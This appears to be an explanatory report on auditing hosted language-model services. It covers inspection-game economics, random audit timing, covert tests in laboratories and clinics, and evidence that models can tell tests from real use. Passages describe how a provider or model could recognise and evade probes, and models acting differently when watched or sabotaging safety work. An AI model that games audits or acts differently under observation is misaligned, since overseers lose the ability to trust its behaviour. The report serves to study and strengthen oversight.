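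The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they do, though nobody has proved it. The proof also assumes that the auditor has limited computing power, and its main guarantee is for auditors who can only send queries. For two simple types of neural network, Goldwasser and colleagues built backdoors that stay hidden even from someone who can inspect the weights and training data. These backdoors rely on stronger assumptions about how hard particular mathematical problems are, and the proofs do not cover how developers train large language models.

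A backdoor of this kind stays hidden because it almost never affects ordinary requests. A provider that substitutes a cheaper model to save money has to do so on many ordinary requests for it to be worthwhile, so such a backdoor is no use to it. Probes that resemble ordinary requests can therefore still catch the substitution.

Some backdoors are easier to reconstruct than the 2022 result might suggest. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied backdoors that an attacker plants only by adding mislabelled examples to the training data. If a model can learn to recognise the secret trigger from those examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn to recognise it by repeating the training. Kaneko found the same pattern in experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. But the defender needs the model's weights and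 examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and a customer who sends probes to a hosted service normally has neither.

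## Should probes arrive at random or on a schedule?

Probes should arrive at random if the checked party might behave better when it expects a check. If the auditor only wants to find accidental faults, a regular schedule is usually just as good and sometimes slightly better. The reasons come from the economics of inspection, which studies how people and firms weigh the gains from cheating against the risk of getting caught.

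### The inspection game

Suppose a customer sends a provider a million requests a week. The provider could secretly route 20 percent of them to a cheaper model and save one cent on each, or $2,000 a week. If the customer finds out, it leaves, and the provider loses $40,000 in future profit. An audit costs the customer $500. Substitution costs the customer $5,000 a week in worse results, which it can recover as a refund if it catches the provider. For now, assume that audits never make mistakes.

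| | Provider is honest | Provider substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Customer audits | Customer −$500, provider $0 | Customer −$500, provider −$38,000 |
| Customer does not audit | Customer $0, provider $0 | Customer −$5,000, provider +$2,000 |

Cheating stops paying when

detection probability × penalty > gain

In this example, the customer has to audit more than 5 percent of weeks. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) notes that detection and penalty affect behaviour only through their product, so a rare check with a heavy penalty deters as well as a frequent check with a light one. In the paper's example, earning a credential reduces an applicant's payoff by 0.6, while faking a report reduces it by 0.2, plus another 2 if an audit exposes the fake. At a 5 percent chance of exposure, faking reduces the payoff by 0.3 on average, so the applicant fakes. At 40 percent, the average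 reduction is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.

Each side's best choice in the table depends on what the other does. If the provider is always honest, the customer saves money by not auditing, but the provider then gains by cheating, which makes auditing worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each side chooses at random with probabilities that leave the other indifferent. The customer audits with probability gain/penalty, which is 5 percent. The provider cheats with probability (cost of an audit)/(loss that an audit prevents), which is 500/5,000, or 10 percent.

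Each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs. Doubling the penalty halves the audit rate but leaves the cheating rate at 10 percent, because the less frequent audits offset the larger penalty. Cutting the cost of an audit to $50 reduces the cheating rate to 1 percent.

The customer does much better by committing to an audit rate in advance. In the mixed equilibrium, it loses an average of $500 a week. If it credibly promises to audit a random 6 percent of weeks, the provider's best response is to be honest, and the customer pays an average of $30 a week. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir call this kind of commitment leadership in *Inspection games* (2002). The customer should therefore announce the rate but keep the dates secret. It also has to keep auditing even when every audit comes back clean and looks like wasted money, which is easier if software or an outside auditor does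 the work.

### How much auditing deters partial substitution

Real audits miss some cheating and sometimes flag honest providers. An honest provider also loses its contract after a false alarm, so only the difference between the detection and false alarm probabilities deters cheating. The 80-query audit that Zhang and colleagues tested on random digits gives realistic figures, with a false alarm rate of 1.7 percent. The last column shows how often the customer would have to run that audit to make each level of substitution unprofitable.

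| Share substituted | Provider's weekly gain | Detection minus false alarms | Weeks to audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $500 | 9 points | 13% |
| 10% | $1,000 | 28 points | 9% |
| 20% | $2,000 | 65 points | 8% |
| 30% | $3,000 | 83 points | 9% |
| 50% | $5,000 | 94 points | 13% |

A customer who audits 10 percent of weeks would deter the middle three levels of substitution but not the first or last. At 5 percent substitution, the substitute's failures are hard to tell from background failures. At 50 percent substitution, the provider earns more, but detection is already near its maximum. Full substitution gains the provider $10,000 a week, so deterring it would require auditing just over a quarter of weeks, even if every audit caught it.

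If a healthy model never fails a probe, very few probes are enough to deter substitution. Suppose the cheaper model fails half the probes it receives and the customer sends one probe a week. A provider that substitutes 20 percent of requests then loses an average of $4,000 a week, twice what it gains. One that substitutes 1 percent gains $100 a week and loses an average of $200. Catching the first provider would take ten weeks on average, and catching the second would take almost four years. This deterrence works only if a single failure proves substitution and the customer acts on it.

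### Checks that the provider can count

An auditor with a fixed number of checks faces a further problem, because the provider may notice each one and work out how many remain. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) calculates the inspector's best plan when every loss to the inspector is an equal gain to the other side. Suppose the inspector has one check to use over ten weeks, and a cheat loses as much if caught as it gains if not. The inspector should use the check in the first week with probability 1/11. While the check remains unused, the probability rises each week, to 1/10 in the second week and so on up to 1/3 in the ninth. If the check is still unused in the tenth week, the inspector should always use it then.

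This plan makes the check equally likely in each of the first nine weeks and twice as likely in the last. Even so, a provider that plans to cheat once can expect to keep 82 percent of its gain, partly because it can cheat freely after the check. In von Stengel's version with commitment, the inspected party acts legally for as long as checks remain. An auditor of a model service can avoid running out of checks by deciding at random each week whether to check, regardless of what happened in earlier weeks, so that the provider never knows that the last check has passed.

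### Why information and deterrence call for different timetables

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies a regulator that inspects a firm and publishes what it finds. The firm pays no fine but earns more when the public thinks its quality is high. Its quality changes from time to time, and effort makes high quality more likely. Inspections therefore inform the regulator and give the firm a reason to make an effort.

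If the regulator mainly wants information, it should inspect at regular intervals. Just after an inspection, the regulator knows the firm's quality, so another inspection would teach it little. As that knowledge goes out of date, a new inspection becomes more valuable and is eventually worth the cost. Random timing would waste some inspections by placing them close together.

If the regulator mainly wants the firm to make an effort, it should inspect at a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of an inspection in the next moment is the same however long ago the last one was. Under a regular schedule, the firm has the least reason to make an effort just after an inspection. The regulator has to make the intervals short enough to motivate the firm even then, which gives the firm more incentive than it needs the rest of the time. A constant rate avoids this excess because the firm's incentive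 stays the same over time.

The mathematics shows how much this saves. An inspection T months away has a deterrent value of e^(−δT), where δ measures how quickly distance weakens it. Distance matters because the firm cares less about later profits and because its quality may change again before the inspection. The firm keeps up full effort only if the average deterrent value of the next inspection is at least some minimum, v, at every moment. That requires either

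a regular inspection every ln(1/v)/δ months, or

random inspections at a rate of δv/(1 − v) a month

If δ is 1 and v is 0.5, the regular schedule needs 1.44 inspections a month and the random one needs 1.

When both purposes matter, the best policy can combine scheduled and random inspections. After inspecting a firm, the regulator leaves it alone for a fixed period. When that period ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and the rest at random times, at a constant rate.

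A holiday would be a mistake against a provider that can switch models instantly, because the provider could substitute another model throughout the holiday and restore the genuine one a second before it ends. The theory tolerates a holiday because a firm that neglects its quality today may still have poor quality when the inspector returns. Varas and colleagues' own results support this distinction, since the best policy approaches a constant inspection rate with no holiday as quality changes faster and inspections become correspondingly cheaper.

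### When regular checks can deter

The advantage of random timing depends partly on whether a check reveals past behaviour. If an inspection exposes any shirking since the project began, and the employer ends the project when shirking is found, a fixed date can deter shirking as well as a random one, because the worker cannot undo earlier shirking before the inspector arrives. Whether fixed or random timing is cheaper depends on what the work is for.

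Regular inspection dates deter shirking with the fewest inspections when effort mainly brings a breakthrough closer, as in a start-up. Shirking then prolongs the project, so a shirker expects to still be there for a distant inspection. When effort mainly prevents breakdowns, as at a nuclear plant, random checks at a constant rate require fewer inspections. Shirking may end the project before a distant inspection, which makes that inspection less of a threat than a check that may come at any moment.

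A probe shows only how the service handled that one request. A provider that substituted another model all day yesterday and stopped this morning will pass today's probes, and the substitution will go undiscovered unless a probe arrived yesterday. By contrast, an auditor who examines complete, tamper-proof records of which model wrote each reply could reasonably come on a fixed date.

### Whether to announce what the auditor will test

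Secrecy can backfire if the auditor has very few checks. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares school exams with speed enforcement. Police who spread a few patrols over many roads may deter nobody, but announcing where the patrols are at least slows the traffic there. Lazear concludes that when pupils find learning hard, schools should announce exactly what a test will cover, because these pupils need concentrated incentives.

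Suppose an auditor of a model service can check one of ten languages each month, and the provider gains $100 for each language in which it cheats. If the auditor chooses the language at random and keeps it secret, a $500 penalty amounts to an expected penalty of only $50 per language, so the provider cheats in all ten. Announcing the language in advance keeps the provider honest in that one. If the penalty is $1,500, the expected penalty under a secret choice is $150 per language, which keeps the provider honest in all ten, while an announcement would still protect only one.

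The same reasoning can apply to time. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) show in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* that police who want to minimise crime may do best with occasional periods of unusually heavy surveillance. An auditor whose budget is too small to deter cheating all year might still deter it during an announced week of heavy probing. But probes are usually cheap enough to run at a deterrent rate all year, and the auditor would learn little about the other 51 weeks from an announced one.

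### What nursing homes do between inspections

Inspections of US nursing homes are unannounced, but the law requires each home to be inspected at least every 15 months, and homes to be inspected about once a year on average. As a result, 74 percent of inspections come between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) uses daily payroll records from 2017 to 2019 and data on patient care to build an index of each home's effort, then compares the same home at different points in its inspection cycle.

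After an inspection, effort declined but stayed high for about 20 weeks, while inspectors could return to see whether the home had fixed its problems. It was lowest in the middle of the cycle, when an inspection was very unlikely, and rose as the next one approached. Patients' survival followed the same pattern, and mortality was 5.4 percent lower when effort was one standard deviation higher. The patients' predicted survival, based on their health before admission, hardly changed over the cycle, so a different mix of patients is unlikely to explain the pattern.

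Nursing homes' effort rose steeply when the risk of inspection went from almost nothing to modest, and less steeply after that. A steady, modest risk should therefore produce more effort than a long safe period followed by a high risk. Gandhi and colleagues simulated this with a model of how homes respond. They estimate that the threat of inspections now saves 886 lives a year and that unpredictable timing would raise this by 10 percent, as much as 10 percent more inspections would. The 2025 version of their paper puts the gain at 12 percent. The *Senior Care Policy Brief* (2026) from LTCCC, a group that campaigns for nursing-home residents, puts the gain at about 92 lives a year.

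Under random inspections, regulators would know only 2.7 percent less about the homes' quality in an average week. Perfectly regular inspections would give them less than 1 percent more information than they have now, but would save 12.9 percent fewer lives. These figures come from simulations, and no regulator has yet tried the random timetable, but the pattern of effort and survival used in the simulations comes from real records.

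### What cities do when the air monitor is off

The US Environmental Protection Agency publishes a calendar each year showing when its part-time air monitors will run. Many measure fine particles one day in six. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to examine pollution at 1,193 of these sites on the other five days.

Pollution was 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the average difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was over 7 percent when the county's pollution in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and close to zero when pollution had been far below the limit. There was no gap near monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared when a monitor that ran every sixth day closed. Pollution then rose on the days the monitor would have run, which suggests that people had been cutting pollution on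 those days rather than moving it to others.

Local governments may have helped. Across 346 reporting areas, they were 10 percent more likely on monitored days to issue public warnings, which ask residents to drive less and save energy.

Monitors that ran one day in three showed a gap of less than 0.3 percent, which was not statistically significant. Checking twice as often may therefore remove much of the incentive to game the schedule, though Zou found signs of gaming at some of these sites too. More frequent monitoring also costs more. The agency put the annual cost of a site at about $21,000 for monitoring one day in six and $41,000 for monitoring every day.

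A model provider could exploit a known calendar far more easily than a city can, because the provider needs only one routing rule, while cutting pollution for a day requires many people to change what they do. Judging by the 7 percent figure, an average can also hide the worst cheating. A provider might cheat most when its servers are full and the genuine model is most expensive to run.

### Building a random timetable

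To keep the hazard rate constant, the auditor draws the gaps between probes from an exponential distribution. For each gap, a computer picks a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates

gap = −(average gap) × ln(U)

If probes arrive at random, at an average of ten an hour, the mean gap is six minutes, but a tenth of gaps are shorter than 38 seconds and a twentieth are longer than 18 minutes. The chance of a probe in the next minute is always about 15 percent, whether the last one came ten seconds or half an hour ago.

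If the auditor sends one probe at a random minute in each hour, a provider that notices the probe can cheat safely until the hour ends. A probe at five past leaves 55 safe minutes, and on average half of every hour is safe. The same problem arises if the auditor fixes the number of probes for each hour or type of request, as in ordinary stratified sampling. If the provider might cheat, the auditor should fix the average rate for each group and let the actual number vary. With an average of 240 probes a day, the total will be between about 210 and 270 on 95 percent of days. The budget has to cover the busier days, because stopping when the money runs out would let the provider cheat safely for the rest of the day.

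Random timing makes accidental faults only slightly harder to detect, unless they are brief. Probes sent exactly six minutes apart will always catch a fault that breaks every reply for six minutes, while probes sent at random intervals averaging six minutes will catch it 63 percent of the time. For a two-hour fault that breaks 16 percent of replies, the chance of detection is 97 percent with regular probes and 96 percent with random ones. A regular schedule can also miss a recurring fault every time. If a maintenance job disrupts the service for one minute at the start of every hour, probes at three minutes past, nine minutes past and so on will never detect it.

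The timetable also has to stay secret. Computers generate random-looking numbers from a starting value called a seed, and anyone who knows the seed and the program can reproduce every probe time. A seed such as the date or a small whole number is too easy to guess, so the auditor should use a long one from a cryptographic random generator. Before the audit, the auditor can publish a hash of the seed, a short code that identifies it without revealing it. If the auditor publishes the seed afterwards, the provider can confirm that the auditor did not change the timetable.

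Random timing does not help against a provider that can recognise each probe by its content.

### When the checked party is a model

A language model does not pay fines or lose customers, so *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses training in place of a penalty. One model, the solver, answers a question, and another, the auditor, decides whether to send the answer for closer examination. If the examination finds misbehaviour, a training update makes that behaviour less likely. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" only in this sense and do not assume that the model thinks about rewards.

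The equilibrium has the same form as the customer's and provider's. The audit rate equals the solver's extra reward for misbehaving divided by the difference between its rewards for passing and failing an audit. The solver's honesty depends only on the auditor's rewards, so a heavier penalty for the solver again reduces auditing instead of misbehaviour. Because models change gradually during training and may never settle at this equilibrium, Agarwal and colleagues used a controller that kept adjusting both models' rewards. In programming tests with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, this reduced hallucinations by up to 52 percent.

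Probes sent to a deployed model don't change it unless the developer trains on the failures. A customer's probes can therefore put pressure on the provider but can't directly change the model. Training on failures may teach the model to recognise the probes, so the developer should keep some probes out of training to test for this.

Without training, the penalty could be that the developer withdraws the model or restricts what it may do. This can deter only a model that knows about the threat and takes it into account. If 240 of a million daily requests are probes and the model can't tell which, the chance that any one request is a probe is about 1 in 4,000. By the deterrence rule, the model would be deterred only if it gave the penalty over 4,000 times as much weight as the gain from misbehaving once.

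A model that starts each conversation with no memory cannot count probes or detect a gap between them. It may still have access to the date and time, and could behave well at the scheduled hours if the timetable were in its training data or on a web page it can read. An agent that keeps notes between sessions could also learn a regular timetable from experience. Sending probes at random times prevents both, with almost no extra work or expense.

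The model's own statements shouldn't determine how often the auditor checks it either. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyses a model that reports which factors influenced a hiring decision and an auditor who checks factors in proportion to their reported importance. A model that maximises its expected reward reports zero for all five factors, because any other report can trigger a check. Adding a reward for each factor it reports stops this, but the model then gains by claiming influence for factors that had none.

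## How well have covert tests of people and laboratories stayed hidden?

Covert tests of people usually stay hidden. Analysts at a crime laboratory in Houston recognised about 6 percent of the fake cases they received, and in three studies of actors posing as patients, clinicians recognised about 3 percent. Rates this low do an audit little harm, because the auditor can replace the lost probes by sending about 6 percent more. But the figures include only the tests that people admitted to spotting, and a company that handles millions of requests by computer can compare them in ways that no analyst or clinician can.

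### Fake cases in a crime laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center analyses evidence, mostly for the city's police. Accredited laboratories must give their analysts regular proficiency tests, and the analysts normally know when they are being tested. In September 2015, the laboratory also began adding fake cases to the ordinary workload. Its head of quality said in the announcement that people who know about a test are likely to take more care (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2015). Because the laboratory had announced the tests, staff knew to expect fake cases but not which cases were fake.

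*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality team built the test cases. For a drink-driving case, the team bought blood with a known alcohol concentration, removed the supplier's label and put the tubes in the kit that police officers use. It reserved a genuine police case number from around the date of the invented offence, then took a suspect's name from a fake-name website and an address from an online map. For a fingerprint case, a volunteer whose prints were already in the local database under a false name handled an object such as a tool or a drinks can.

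The cases then followed the same route as real evidence, with staff taking them to the police property room and labeling them with its barcodes. Each request for analysis carried the name of a real officer who had agreed to this, and the team told the officer about the case so that he or she could answer an analyst's questions. By 2018, the team aimed to submit fake cases equal to 5 percent of each section's monthly work.

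From 2015 to 2018, the team submitted 973 blind samples. Analysts completed 901 of them and recognised 51 as tests. Examiners knew about 40 of the 901, which were second opinions on firearms evidence, so the recognition rate for hidden cases was 51 out of 861, or 5.9 percent.

| Type of work | Hidden cases completed | Recognised | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol and drugs in blood or urine | 381 | 13 | 3% |
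| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 11% |
| Comparing fingerprints | 107 | 1 | 1% |
| Developing fingerprints on objects | 34 | 3 | 9% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12% |
| DNA and body fluids | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Phones, audio and video | 14 | 0 | 0% |

The zeros mean little, since 16 unrecognised DNA cases are compatible with a true rate as high as 17 percent.

Paperwork revealed many of the tests. The handwriting on some forms was too neat to pass for a police officer's, so the quality team began writing with their non-dominant hands. In one fingerprint case, the log of everyone who had held the item included the quality team.

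Sometimes the evidence looked wrong. One examiner thought the fired evidence in a case was "too clean", and a crowbar had prints where nobody using it would have held it. The drug samples the team first bought from a supplier did not look like the drugs sold on Houston's streets, which probably contributed to the high rate for seized drugs.

Analysts also noticed repetition. One batch of blood tubes contained several kits with consecutive case numbers. Two analysts who worked near each other received portions of the same drug sample and saw that their results were almost identical. A firearms examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection. Another had never examined the gun she received, but correctly suspected a test because it "smelled familiar".

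The team learned all this by giving a coffee-shop gift card to any analyst who correctly identified a fake case and explained the clue. A wrong guess cost the analyst a dollar. Counting wrong guesses matters because an analyst who called every case a test would have a perfect recognition rate. In the first four years, the laboratory's director collected only a couple of dollars, so analysts seldom reported a real case as a test.

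The Dutch National Police ran a smaller trial in 2015 and 2016. Firearms examiners completed 779 real cases and 21 hidden tests. They recognised three of the tests because each request combined cartridge cases from more than one gun of the same calibre, which real requests rarely do.

### What the fake cases found

All 901 completed cases in Houston counted as satisfactory. When a result surprised the quality team, the team's own preparation was at fault. In one case, an analyst reported cocaine and methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The analyst was right, because the team had contaminated the sample. An auditor of a language model should likewise check the answer key before blaming the service.

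The cases exposed two weaknesses in procedure. An analyst copying text messages from a phone captured only parts of them, and the laboratory then rewrote its instructions. In a drugs case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box on a form requesting fingerprint work on the packaging. A test handed directly to the analyst would probably not have included that form.

Hidden cases were also useful after an accident in 2016, when a refrigerator holding 529 samples failed for almost four hours. Sixteen of the samples were fake cases with known alcohol concentrations, and later analysis showed that their concentrations had not changed.

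Marking results only as pass or fail can hide a pattern. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* (Moral, Hundel and colleagues, 2019) reports on 317 of the Houston blood cases. All 89 alcohol-free samples came back negative, and the average results for the rest were 0.4 to 6.3 percent below target, within the laboratory's stated uncertainty of about 9 percent. But every sample prepared at 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres, the usual US drink-driving limit, came back below that limit, at 0.073 to 0.078. Either the laboratory measured slightly low or the purchased blood was slightly weak.

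The later firearms study raises a different problem, which is how to mark "inconclusive" answers. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) covers 51 hidden cases from December 2015 to June 2021, in which examiners judged whether bullets and cartridge cases came from the same gun. Across 558 judgments with a known answer, the examiners never matched items from different guns and never ruled out a true match. However, they answered "inconclusive" in 40.3 percent of the judgments overall, with a rate of 31 percent for true matches and 74 percent for true non-matches.

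The laboratory accepts "inconclusive" as a sound answer when the marks are poor, and the team had deliberately made many of the comparisons hard. Counting every "inconclusive" as a failure gives a failure rate of 40 percent, but counting every one as a pass would give a perfect record to an examiner who always answered "inconclusive". An auditor of a language model also has to decide how to score refusals and replies of "I don't know", and should do so before sending the probes.

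Neuman and colleagues describe the examiners as truly unaware of the tests, although Hundl and colleagues had found that examiners recognized a test three times in the first 25 firearms cases. The comparisons were also grouped into cases, typically of about nine items each, so they provide less evidence than 558 independent tests would.

### Announced and blind tests of the same laboratories

A party that treats recognised tests more carefully should do better on announced tests than on hidden ones. Hundl and colleagues describe a national US study from 1977 in which laboratories received both kinds. The laboratories missed more true positives and reported more false positives on the hidden samples.

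In a comparison by the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC), most laboratories had perfect scores on announced tests but scored at least 27 percentage points lower on samples that arrived among their ordinary work with invented paperwork. Laboratories had given the announced samples to their most experienced staff, analysed them repeatedly or sent them to another laboratory. A reseller that forwards recognised probes to the genuine model does much the same as a laboratory that sends its test samples elsewhere.

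Announced tests still help locate a known problem. *Laboratory evaluation and assistance efforts* (Boone, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) describes how CDC staff visited laboratories that had done badly on quarterly mailed tests and used carefully measured samples to find the source of the errors.

Davis, Hawks and Blanke also used both methods in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing* (1988). As part of work on accreditation rules, they sent announced and blind samples to 50 commercial laboratories that had volunteered. They added drugs to some samples of drug-free urine, at the levels that casual use would produce, and left the rest drug-free to check for false positives.

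US transport rules later required employers to send blind specimens to the laboratories that tested their workers' urine. The Department of Transportation (2017) ended this requirement from January 2018. Crime laboratories, by contrast, may be moving towards blind testing, as ASTM's *New Practice for Intralaboratory Blind Quality Control Programs Specific to Seized-Drugs Analysis* proposes the first minimum requirements for programmes like Houston's in seized-drugs analysis.

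An auditor of a language model can make the same comparison by sending some probes labelled as tests and others in disguise. If the service fails the disguised probes more often, it is probably treating known tests differently. For example, if it fails 5 percent of disguised probes and 1 percent of labelled ones, the auditor would need about 390 of each kind for a 95 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent limit on false alarms. The comparison cannot detect special treatment if the service also recognises the disguised probes, because it will then treat both kinds the same way.

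### Actors who pose as patients

Companies have long hired "mystery shoppers" to pose as customers and report on the service. Health researchers have measured the method more carefully than most. They train people, known as standardised patients, to visit different doctors with the same invented illness and record what happens.

*Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* (Daniels, Kwan and colleagues, 2019) combined 3,086 visits in China, India, Kenya and South Africa. In the basic case, the patient complained of a cough lasting two or three weeks and, if asked, mentioned other symptoms such as night sweats. A suitable response was to order a chest X-ray or a laboratory test for tuberculosis. The share of visits that led to either ranged from 4 percent at unqualified private clinics in the Indian city of Patna to 90 percent at county hospitals in China.

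In China and Delhi, researchers returned some weeks later and openly asked the same doctors what they would do for such a patient. The doctors chose a suitable diagnostic test more often than in the covert visits, by 47 percentage points in China and 62 in Delhi. Some of this gap reflects effort rather than awareness of being assessed, since recommending an X-ray in an interview is easier than arranging one in a busy clinic. Still, the gap shows that correct answers in an open assessment can greatly overstate performance in ordinary work.

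Few doctors seem to notice the actors who pose as patients. The review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* cites three studies that used experienced actors and reported detection rates of 3 percent. In *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*, Kwan, Daniels and colleagues (2019) report that doctors in an Indian trial of the tuberculosis cases detected a very small percentage. *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, a Chinese study of online consultations in 2022, reported a rate of zero because no doctor voiced suspicion.

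That zero is weaker evidence than Houston's rates, because a doctor who suspects a test has little reason to say so and may instead be more careful. *Use of Simulated Patients to Evaluate Combined Oral Contraceptive Dispensing Practices* had a better method. Pharmacists were asked to telephone whenever they suspected a covert visit and to give the date, time and drug dispensed, so that the researchers could check each report against the real schedule. The researchers planned to exclude detected visits from the results. This removes visits in which suspicion may have changed the pharmacist's behaviour, but it could also remove the most observant pharmacists.

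Researchers use several methods to keep the tests hidden. For *Does increased provider effort improve quality of care?*, they obtained consent from clinic managers one to four months beforehand without revealing which illnesses would be presented. In *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, a Dutch study of out-of-hours medical centres, the callers rang from their own homes on different days of the week, which also helped them reach different staff. Researchers in Pakistan trained members of the public for two months instead of using professional performers, according to *Using Unannounced Standardized Patients to Assess the Quality of Tuberculosis Care*.

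Some situations are too hard to fake. Actors posing as patients cannot show a broken leg, and they have no genuine records in an advanced insurance system. Daniels and colleagues explain that repeat visits are also difficult, because doctors give different treatments at the first visit and the patients no longer present the same case at the second. Long conversations with a language model have the same problem, because each reply affects what a believable user would write next. Two services soon face different questions, so the auditor can't use one fixed answer key for both.

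### Planted questions in paid crowd work

Online pieceworkers can make a more organised effort to spot the gold questions that companies plant, because they can pool what they see. Checco, Bates and Demartini showed how in *All That Glitters Is Gold* (2018), using a browser plug-in that sends each participating worker's questions to a shared server, which works out which ones are probably gold. The system relies on companies having to reuse a limited stock of gold questions.

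Reusing gold questions can reveal which ones they are. Suppose a company wants three workers to label each of 10,000 images, and every page shows nine of these images and one gold question chosen at random from a pool of 50. The job takes about 3,330 pages, so each gold question appears about 67 times, compared with three times for each real image.

A group that completes a tenth of the pages will see each gold question 6.7 times on average. Anything it sees four times must be gold, because no real image appears that often. The group would identify about 90 percent of the gold questions by this rule alone, without mistakes, even if no worker saw the same one twice. The company could defeat this method by using each gold question at most three times, but it would then need more than 1,100 of them instead of 50.

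### When a computer looks for the tests

All requests pass through the provider's own machines, so it could spot repeated probes without organising a group. If an auditor sends 240 probes a day from a pool of 500, each probe appears about 14 times a month. A program that counts repeated texts could pick them out even if every copy came from a different account. Popular short requests also recur, but a long, unusual question that arrives 14 times in identical words is suspicious.

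Houston reduced the problem by sending related cases to different analysts. An auditor testing a model provider should assume that one party sees every query, and so use each probe only once with that provider. Reusing a probe later with a second provider is safer, though two resellers may buy from the same supplier.

A provider can also act on much weaker suspicions than a person can. Suppose 240 of a million daily requests are probes, and a detection program catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of real requests. It flags about 10,200 requests a day, of which only 216 are probes. An analyst in Houston who was wrong 98 percent of the time would soon stop guessing, but a cheating provider can send all the flagged requests to the genuine model. The provider gives up 1 percent of its savings from substitution, and the auditor needs ten times as many probes to reach the substitute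 model as often.

The provider has no reason to report its suspicions either, whatever the reward, so the auditor has to look for indirect signs. One way is to compare old probes with new ones of the same type and difficulty. If a service passes the old ones more often, it may have learned to recognise them. A developer checking its own service can search it for any rule that treats the probes differently.

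Houston's practice of sending tests through the normal channel applies more directly to language models. Houston's tests arrive through the police property room, and an outside auditor can similarly send queries using the kind of account, software and payment method that ordinary customers use.

If the model itself is under suspicion, its position is closer to a Houston analyst's than to a provider's, because it normally cannot compare one conversation with another. The clues most likely to reveal a test are therefore those within a single case, such as a bullet that is too clean or signs that a crowbar was held in an unnatural way.

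## Can a language model tell a probe from a real request?

Language models can often tell a test from real use, though they make many mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from whole benchmarks and from long agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools. A single short question contains fewer clues, but a model may still recognise it as a test if it reads like an exam question.

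A model's ability to recognize probes matters most when the auditor suspects the model itself. A cheating provider has other ways to spot probes, though it could also use a language model.

### Ability, habit and behaviour

"Test awareness" can mean an ability, a habit or a change in behaviour, and researchers measure each in its own way.

Researchers measure whether a model can tell a test from real use by showing it a transcript (the full record of a conversation or task) and asking which of the two it came from. Sometimes they show it one transcript of each kind and ask which is the test, or let it finish a task and then ask whether that task was a test.

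Many models write out their reasoning before they reply. Researchers measure how often a model brings up being tested, without being asked, by having another model search the reasoning and the reply for such remarks.

Researchers measure a change in behaviour by running the same task twice, once with the model believing it is in a test and once without that belief. They can create the belief by telling the model it is being tested, editing its written reasoning, or altering its internal activations.

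A model that recognises probes can spoil an audit only if it treats them differently from other requests. If it treats them the same, it will fail as many probes as it would have without recognising them.

### What models can identify when asked

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) traces the first systematic measurement to *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025). Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models to classify each as a test or real use. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

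EvalDetectBench repeats the exercise with 746 newer transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models acted as judges. Each answered up to five yes-or-no questions about a transcript, and its score for the transcript was the share of answers that pointed to a test. AUROC ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Their developers have since released stronger models, which may well score higher.

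The wording of the questions affected the results. The fixed set that Needham's team used understated some models' AUROC by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each judge from a list of 20. One question on the list is whether the person asking already seems to know what a good reply would look like, and for a known-answer probe the true answer is always yes.

Li and colleagues also found that judges' scores were biased by which model wrote the replies in a transcript. They had six models judge real coding sessions written by the same six. Every judge rated the sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use, and the writer's identity explained 11.25 percent of the variation in scores. It should have explained none, since all the sessions were real. Having the judge rewrite up to nine of the last messages did not remove the effect. If a study takes its tests from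 one model and its real conversations from another, a judge's score will partly reflect writing style. A model that receives a single question has no earlier replies to judge from, so scores from long transcripts may not apply to it.

Models were much worse at telling simulated from real work when the tasks were realistic coding, in a study that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, published in April 2026. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) summarised tasks from records of the institute's staff using Claude Code. Another model then played the user and the computer system while the tested model did the same tasks again. Three Claude models compared the real records with the simulated ones. The best picked out the simulation 62 percent of the time, and most did worse than chance. All the real records came from one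 model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the bias that Li and colleagues found could have shifted these figures in either direction.

The same simulation was less convincing when the task itself was unusual. In some scenarios, the model had to help with AI safety research and could sabotage it. All three models judged these scenarios more test-like than real coding work. Souly and colleagues therefore separate clues in the task from clues in the surroundings, such as a tool that returns implausible results. Clues in the task do less harm if real users send the same kind of task, because the model will then be just as likely to treat their requests as tests.

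### Why silence does not show unawareness

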